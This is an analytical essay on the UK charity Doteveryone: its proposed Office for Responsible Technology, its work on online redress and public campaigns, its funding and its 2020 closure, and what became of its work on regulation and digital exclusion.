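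The best support for the industry lever is that 79% of workers who reported a concern said it was resolved satisfactorily, which suggests that speaking up works in many companies. Yet more workers chose government regulation than any other option as the most effective way to make companies consider the consequences of technology, and only 2% chose a voluntary commitment like the Hippocratic oath.

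### The Office for Responsible Technology

Doteveryone had already proposed more regulation, though it changed its mind about what kind. In May 2018, its *Regulating for Responsible Technology* argued for an independent internet regulator. By October, after 48 interviews with regulators, lawyers, technologists and others, Doteveryone had concluded that a single regulator "couldn't work", because digital technology now affected every sector and such a regulator would soon have ended up regulating everything.

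Doteveryone's *Introducing the Office for Responsible Technology* proposed a body that would mostly help Britain's existing regulators. It would have three functions.

Doteveryone wanted the Office for Responsible Technology to empower regulators because it had found gaps in their powers and expertise. Ofcom, the communications regulator, could not oversee what people posted on social media unless Parliament extended its remit. Others lacked expertise. Christopher Wylie, who exposed Cambridge Analytica, said the data protection regulator had asked him questions "that a database engineer would not ask". Doteveryone's post *The Office for Responsible Technology* argued that the country's 90 or so regulators could not all afford people with that expertise. The Office would employ experts for them to share, recommend new powers to Parliament and warn regulators about upcoming technologies.

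The Office would also inform the public and policymakers. It would commission research on the benefits and harms of technology, publish plain advice, and consult people on hard choices, such as how to weigh free speech against protection from abuse. Doteveryone's surveys had found that 92% of people wanted a single place to learn their rights online.

Its third function was to support redress, or putting things right for people who had been harmed. Companies would handle complaints first, and the Office would audit how well they did so, for instance by spot-checking their hotlines. If a company and a user still disagreed, the Office or an ombudsman would mediate. The post on redress in the same series (2018) added that any remedy one person won should be available to others with the same problem, such as older people who never saw a job advert because of how a company had targeted it.

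The Office would have audited companies and perhaps fined them, as regulators do, although Doteveryone insisted it would not be "another 'command-and-control'" regulator. This might have caused trouble, because the Office would also have been advising other regulators on how to handle the same companies.

Doteveryone estimated that the Office would cost about £37 million a year and said the benefits could repay this "a hundred times over", or £3.7 billion, but gave no calculation. It wanted the government to create the Office by expanding the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. A House of Lords committee recorded the proposal in its report *Regulating in a digital world*.

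The redress post also partly answered Donald Clark's 2015 complaint that national rules cannot control a borderless internet. Britain could seek enforcement agreements with other countries, require foreign companies to name a legal representative in Britain, and publicly shame those that refused to take part. Only the second was fully within Britain's control, and shame seems unlikely to work on a company that had already been through the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

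### Complaints and online harms

In April 2019 the government published its Online Harms White Paper, which proposed a legal duty of care on online companies and a regulator to enforce it. Doteveryone now had a likely law to influence, so it concentrated on redress. *Better Redress for the Digital Age* (Massey, Pope and colleagues, 2020) reported that 26% of people had complained about a problem online and found that nothing happened, and only 34% knew where to go for help.

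They argued that the regulator should judge how companies handle complaints, not the outcomes, because many services are free and a refund would not help someone who has received threats. They offered seven principles for a good process. It should be as well designed as the rest of the service, available where the problem occurs, and simple. Companies should tell people what is happening at each step, direct them to the right organisation, and publish data on complaints. The regulator should expect less of small firms than of large ones.

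The weakness of this approach is that a company could answer every complaint quickly and politely and change nothing. In Doteveryone's own research, many people complained to stop the same thing from happening again, which is an outcome. Massey and colleagues partly allowed for this by asking companies to publish the design changes they made in response to complaints.

The planned regulator would not take up individual cases, so Massey and colleagues looked to "super-complainants", organisations with the right to raise a widespread problem with a regulator. In other industries, the regulator has to reply within 90 days. Which?, the consumer group, had used this power on behalf of rail passengers who didn't know they could claim for delays. Massey and colleagues wanted charities to do the same for online harms, by collecting unresolved complaints and passing on any pattern or important test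 case. They had mapped nearly 100 organisations in the field but found many of them young and short of money. Someone whose complaint was neither part of a pattern nor an important test case would still have had nowhere to take it.

Doteveryone also built a prototype, the Online Resolution Service, with the complaints company Resolver. It asked users eight questions, explained their rights, and would have sent the complaint to the right company, regulator or police force. A few weeks later it would have emailed users to ask whether the problem was solved. Charities would have written the advice and received statistics on what was going wrong. Doteveryone tested the prototype with the public and with charities, but because of the pandemic it spoke to only one small technology company. Doteveryone asked the government to fund a real version.

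### Why "people power" was the hardest

Robinson did not want to suggest that "the establishment and industry can sort all this". Public demand was supposed to work as a lever because technology companies need users. Doteveryone's *If we are the product, let's use our power* (2018) argued that people should therefore demand products that work the way they want. One user leaving makes no difference, so the argument depends on large numbers of people acting together.

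In its main experiment, though, Doteveryone asked people to act individually. In the summer of 2018 it launched Be a Better Internetter, which it called a "digital public health campaign", with help from the Guardian and an advertising agency. Three cheerful adverts, one with a dancing pair of sunglasses, led people to tips on private browsing, privacy settings and putting a social media feed in date order. The tips on feeds got the most clicks, but Doteveryone admitted in *Some lessons from building a digital public health campaign* (2018) that it did not know why, or whether anyone had followed the advice.

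The campaign had a decent audience for a small charity. In *Engaging the Public with Responsible Technology*, Miller (2019) reports 2,187,000 impressions (times an advert appeared on a screen) in the first month and 81,332 website visits over three months. She acknowledged that neither figure shows that anyone's behaviour changed. Doteveryone also decided that it had tried to cover too many subjects, and that there was "a fine line between empowering the public and blaming them". For example, telling people to spend less time on an app that is addictive by design makes them responsible for a problem the company created.

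Before the campaign began, Robinson called people power the hardest lever because so much of the work "feels a lot to ask individuals to engage in". A person who spends an evening on privacy settings may never notice the benefit and has no effect on the company's plans.

Collective action was meant to solve this. Robinson mentioned work with Citizens Advice, the national advice charity, on ways for people to hold companies and government to account together. She also pointed to the ratings that gig workers earn from customers. A driver with years of good ratings on one platform cannot take them to another, which makes it harder to leave a bad employer, and no driver can fix that alone. She gave little detail about either project, and Doteveryone's later ideas for collective redress were much more developed.

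Doteveryone's *The perils of public engagement* (April 2019) openly asked whether awareness campaigns worked at all. For her report that October, Miller tried to find out through a ten-day online discussion among 24 people, followed by a workshop. She looked at whether they had the capability, opportunity and motivation to change what they did. People who were confident but knew little tended to dismiss advice as too obvious. Others tried to change their settings and got lost in the menus. One gave up Facebook and Instagram for a couple of days, then went back out of boredom. Some finished the research more worried than when they started, including one who was "even less trusting than I was before".

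The group was small, but it supported the 2017 focus groups' suggestion that people lacked power as well as information. People power now depended on ministers, because Miller recommended an independent regulator with a proper system of redress, and government research into who could speak up for the public on technology.

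## Was Doteveryone too broad, and what did it change?

By 2019 Doteveryone was trying to influence companies, ministers and the public at once, on a wide range of subjects. The timeline in its closing report lists 26 projects, events and publications in five years. They include digital mentors for MPs, the future of libraries, care for people with life-limiting illnesses, Parliament's scrutiny of Brexit regulations, feminist science fiction, facial recognition, gig work and public procurement. At that rate Doteveryone would have just met the lecture's target of 50 significant projects in ten years, though some of the 26 may not count as significant projects, such as a guide to writing reports.

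The team doing all this was small. Doteveryone's *2018/19 Annual Review* (2019) lists 16 people, including an intern and an office manager. The income and spending in the table below come from the Charity Commission's *Financial history DOTEVERYONE*. The funds left in 2018 and 2019 come from the annual review, and the other figures in that column are calculated from the accounts.

| Year to 31 March | Income | Spending | Funds left |
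|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £1.95 million | £1.58 million | £638,000 |
| 2018 | £918,000 | £1.15 million | £406,000 |
| 2019 | £1.15 million | £1.11 million | £452,000 |
| 2020 | £738,000 | £1.09 million | about £99,000 |
| 2021 | £218,000 | £317,000 | about nil |

After it gave up the skills programme, Doteveryone spent about £1.1 million a year in total, including rent and salaries. Its work on social care shows the difficulty. It spent months with care workers, families and providers. It found that the sector's data had serious gaps and often went unused, that people needed skilled help with technology, and that suspicion and fear put them off new tools. It published a report, a short documentary and a science fiction film. Persuading thousands of care providers to act on these findings would take years, and Doteveryone closed the year after it published them.

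Funding probably explains some of the breadth. In 2018/19 two-thirds of Doteveryone's income came from Omidyar, BT and Sage. Much of the rest came in smaller sums for particular jobs, such as £92,130 from Google's charitable arm for the care research and £9,960 from the House of Commons for the Brexit work. A charity in that position can't easily turn down a grant just because the subject is new to it.

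Doteveryone also risked repeating what others had done. Muniz Piniella (2017), a contributor to a free software mailing list, wrote in *Information about the think tank Doteveryone* that he had told the charity it "might be reinventing the wheel" on many of its issues. He had pointed it towards Consumers International and the Open Rights Group, among others. His complaint was about duplication, which is related to breadth because a small team that keeps changing subject will often meet people who have worked on the new one for years.

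### The defence of breadth

Laura James addressed the question of breadth in *Where we need responsible technology* (2017). People often asked her which technologies Doteveryone cared about, and she replied that it worked on "systems", meaning the ways people, organisations and technology affect one another. She listed eight problems, from the power of the big platforms to the shortage of money for maintaining software. Several spanned more than one of the usual subjects. For example, a £1,000 smartphone almost certainly has stronger encryption than a £50 one, so security is partly a question of poverty. A charity that worked only on security or only on poverty might miss the connection.

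This is a good reason to think broadly, but it doesn't help a team of 16 choose what to work on. James's eight problems included surveillance capitalism (the business of making money from people's data), misinformation and the accountability of algorithms, each of which could have occupied the whole charity. She acknowledged that many other organisations were working on these topics, which makes it more important to know which part Doteveryone could do better than the others.

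Cassie Robinson's argument for working on all three levers is stronger. If companies ignore voluntary tools, a regulator can press them, and if ministers lose interest, the public can complain. But an organisation can use all three levers on a single subject. Doteveryone came close to this with its work on complaints, which was much more developed than most other projects on the timeline.

Doteveryone's last defence was that it never meant to finish the work itself. When it closed, it described its role as "to provoke change" and "to drive others to deliver that". A small body can be broad on those terms, because starting an argument takes fewer resources than running a service. But the plan depends on somebody else being willing and able to take over, and the first organisation to do so, the Tech Partnership, closed 18 months after it took on the skills programme.

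### Coldicutt's doubts

Rachel Coldicutt gave her final talk as chief executive in Bradford on 27 November 2019, the day before she left. In *Better than ethics*, Coldicutt (2019) said that some of the charity's work on measuring digital understanding "might have slightly missed the point". She argued that nobody could understand the whole digital world any more, and that expecting individuals to try was disempowering. European data protection law might give people a right to an explanation of an automated decision, she said, but it did not give them more time to read it.

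She was just as doubtful about ethical codes. Doteveryone had spent a couple of years compiling a 27-page list of them, but none had "really caught on or changed the world". She suspected companies were using codes to agree on the lowest standard they could credibly get away with. Most of the list was other people's work, but the criticism also applies to Doteveryone's own attempts to define responsible technology.

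Her third point was that Doteveryone had concentrated on the system that would make technology better and had said less about the values behind it. She had recently realised that good methods achieve little without "a compelling vision", which "allows some things to drop away". She did not say that Doteveryone had taken on too much, but it is fair to say that it lacked such a vision when choosing projects.

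She offered a vision of "just enough internet", with products that collect only the data they need, only as much automation as people want, and less time on phones. This is easier to picture than "responsible technology". But she also wanted technology to honour human rights, protect the planet and meet the United Nations' development goals, which would have done little to narrow the charity's work. She ended by asking her listeners to choose just enough internet whenever they had the power to, which put some of the burden back on individuals.

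### What happened to regulation

Three kinds of result are easy to confuse: what Doteveryone did, whether anybody took it up, and whether technology or people's lives improved because of it. The annual review mostly covers the first. It reports, for instance, that tweets about the charity's January 2019 conference had a "potential reach" of 2.8 million, which counts people who could have seen the tweets, whether or not they did.

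Doteveryone had access to the people making policy. Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible for digital policy, gave a keynote speech at the conference and published the Online Harms White Paper less than three months later. Liam Byrne, the opposition's digital spokesman, called Doteveryone's 2018 green paper on regulation "brilliant". Doteveryone said its thinking had "influenced policy in the UK and Europe", but it did not name a decision it had changed. It also said it often worked "behind the scenes", which may well be true but makes its claim of influence hard to check.

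No government has created an Office for Responsible Technology, Doteveryone's main proposal. Doteveryone was still asking for one in May 2020, as SCL's *Doteveryone report recommends creation of an Office for Responsible Technology* (2020) records. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023 and made Ofcom, an existing regulator, responsible for enforcing it.

The Act is closer to what Doteveryone said about complaints. Companies must have a complaints procedure that is easy to use, and approved organisations can bring super-complaints to Ofcom about widespread problems. Doteveryone had recommended both in 2020. But the government had asked about super-complaints in its 2019 white paper, so Doteveryone may have been backing an idea that ministers were already considering. Showing that Doteveryone made a difference would take more direct evidence, such as an official's account of why a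 clause was added.

Part of the Office's job was to warn regulators about new technologies before they did much damage. In a paper for the British Academy, Coldicutt criticises the assumption in current legislation that a digital harm must be apparent to, or affect, a significant share of the population before anyone can act on it. She argues that this makes effective regulation "almost impossible", because acting in time depends on noticing weak early signs. Her criticism suggests that the problem of early warning remained unsolved.

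### What happened in companies

Doteveryone's best evidence of adoption is for its consequence scanning workshop. By 2019 Doteveryone had introduced the method to 55 charities and social enterprises, 26 start-ups, and people from government departments and multinational companies. Many of them may have tried it only once.

Doteveryone said in its closing report that Salesforce had adopted its methods. Salesforce publishes its own guide to running the workshop, which gives the claim some outside support. A British government design team wrote about using the method in 2023, three years after Doteveryone closed, and Jessica Morley and colleagues included it in an academic review of tools for AI ethics. So people with no obligation to Doteveryone thought the method was worth using, or at least worth knowing about.

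None of this shows that the method made a product safer. A training guide is evidence that Salesforce teaches the workshop, but a company can teach a workshop without changing what it builds. A feature that a team dropped or redesigned after a session would be better evidence, and a comparison with similar teams that did not hold one would be better still. The closest evidence from Doteveryone's own work is a few changes that start-ups made or promised during the 2017 trustmark pilot.

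### What happened to public opinion

Doteveryone repeated its survey of public attitudes in 2020 and published the results in May, early in the pandemic. SCL reports that 81% of people said the internet had made life better for people like them, and 58% said it had been good for society. The gap between the two figures had narrowed only slightly since 2018, from 26 percentage points to 23. Nearly half still felt they had no choice but to sign up to services despite their concerns.

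The new survey also gives a rough test of Doteveryone's early belief that understanding technology better would give people more power over it. Doteveryone said that people now better understood how companies collected and used their data. Most had checked their privacy settings and over half had used an ad blocker, though mostly only occasionally. Yet they felt about as powerless as before. The survey doesn't follow the same people over time, so it can't rule out that understanding helped some of them. But if it had helped much, the national figures would probably have shifted at least a little. The result fits Coldicutt's doubts about the work on understanding.

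People were more inclined to look to government. In the same survey, 58% said the technology sector was regulated too little, and they said government and independent regulators had the most responsibility for directing its effects. Fewer than a fifth believed companies designed products with their best interests in mind. Doteveryone could use these figures to press ministers but could hardly take credit for them, because two years of news about Facebook would have reached far more people than a think tank's reports.

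### Why it closed

Doteveryone announced on 28 May 2020 that it was ending its work. It said this was because it had started a debate that was now mainstream and involved many other organisations. Lane Fox said there was too much emphasis in technology on starting things and that "stopping can be important too". This was consistent with her lecture, in which she had expected the new body to make itself redundant.

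The announcement did not mention money. In *Weeknotes* (2020), James quotes Lane Fox as saying that "a small, independent charity hustling for funding" could never have continued the work as larger organisations could. The accounts suggest that funding mattered a good deal. In the year before the closure, Doteveryone spent about £350,000 more than it received, and by the end of March 2020 it had about £99,000 left, roughly five weeks' spending at that year's rate.

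Doteveryone also doesn't seem to have planned its closure far in advance. It advertised for a new chief executive in July 2019, hired a commercial director in August to expand its work with businesses, and appointed three trustees in October with experience in areas such as fundraising. Catherine Miller was still interim chief executive when it closed. James wrote that the job "may not be completely done", and Miller said there was "still a lot of work to do", though the trustees might have decided it was done even if Doteveryone had been well funded.

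Still, closing was probably better than spending a few more years chasing whatever grants were available, which would presumably have left Doteveryone's subjects even more scattered. Donald Clark predicted in 2015 that the money would run out and that the institution would then make survival its purpose. He was roughly right about the money but wrong about what the institution would do.

### The two heirs

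Doteveryone divided its work between two larger organisations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, took the research. It promised to keep Doteveryone's website available, and the site carries a notice that the institute now maintains it. The institute also promised to "take forward" the surveys of public attitudes. It has surveyed the British public with the Alan Turing Institute, publishing the results in 2023 and 2025, but those surveys were about attitudes to AI, so they continued Doteveryone's general subject more than its particular questions about the internet.

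The Open Data Institute, which advises companies and governments on using data well, took on consequence scanning and the other tools for businesses. The Open Data Institute (2020) planned to combine consequence scanning with its own toolkits, market them together, and train its staff to run workshops. It was a sensible choice because various organisations were already using its Data Ethics Canvas. But it focused mainly on data, whereas Doteveryone's method also covered harms unrelated to data, such as the loss of a bus route.

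One organisation took on Doteveryone's research and the other took on its tools. The charity's attempt to use policy, industry and public pressure together ended when it closed. The company was dissolved in November 2021, according to Companies House, and the Charity Commission removed the charity from its register in August 2022.

### Digital exclusion since 2017

Doteveryone's claim in 2017 that the need for basic skills was widely recognised proved too optimistic. The government had other policies on skills, but it did not publish another digital inclusion plan until February 2025, eight years after Doteveryone stopped working on digital inclusion. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* (2026), a progress report, calls the 2025 plan the first for a decade.

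Good Things Foundation's *Basic Digital Skills* (2024) puts the number of adults without the most basic digital skills at 8.5 million, based on a 2023 survey. If the 2017 figure of 11.5 million had kept falling as fast as it did just before the handover, it would have been about 5 million by 2023. The comparison is rough because the test changed in 2018, when the Department for Education and its partners drew up a new skills framework, but progress has clearly been slower than Doteveryone might have hoped.

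The government did offer adults in England free courses in these skills, but only 17,510 people started one in 2022/23, compared with 222,990 course starts for literacy. Good Things Foundation suggests that beginners may not want formal qualifications, and that many need informal support in places such as libraries. Rachel Neaman had drawn a similar lesson from the Croydon and Lewisham pilots in 2016, but nobody with a large enough budget acted on it.

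By March 2026, 1.6 million people still had no internet connection. By its own assessment, the government had delivered or was on track to deliver all its commitments, some of which were undemanding. It counted a ministerial group as delivered, although the group was supposed to meet every quarter and had met only twice in a year. A scheme to donate old government laptops and other devices had given away about 200. More substantially, the government had put £11.9 million into a fund for local projects, and telecoms companies had connected or supported more than a million people through cheaper internet, free data, devices and training.

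The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was also taking over the skills framework and its national survey, which Lloyds Banking Group had looked after since 2018. The framework needed an owner with steady funding, and Doteveryone nearly ran out of money in 2020. Doteveryone could not have done the teaching either, because even the government's new fund, which is about six times the charity's income in its best recorded year, is small compared with the need.

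Doteveryone was therefore right to stop running skills programmes, but it could have kept campaigning about them. Its founder sat in the House of Lords, BT and Lloyds were among its funders, and it was good at getting into the newspapers. Asking every year why Britain had no plan for people who were still offline would have taken few resources and been a clear case of provoking others to deliver.
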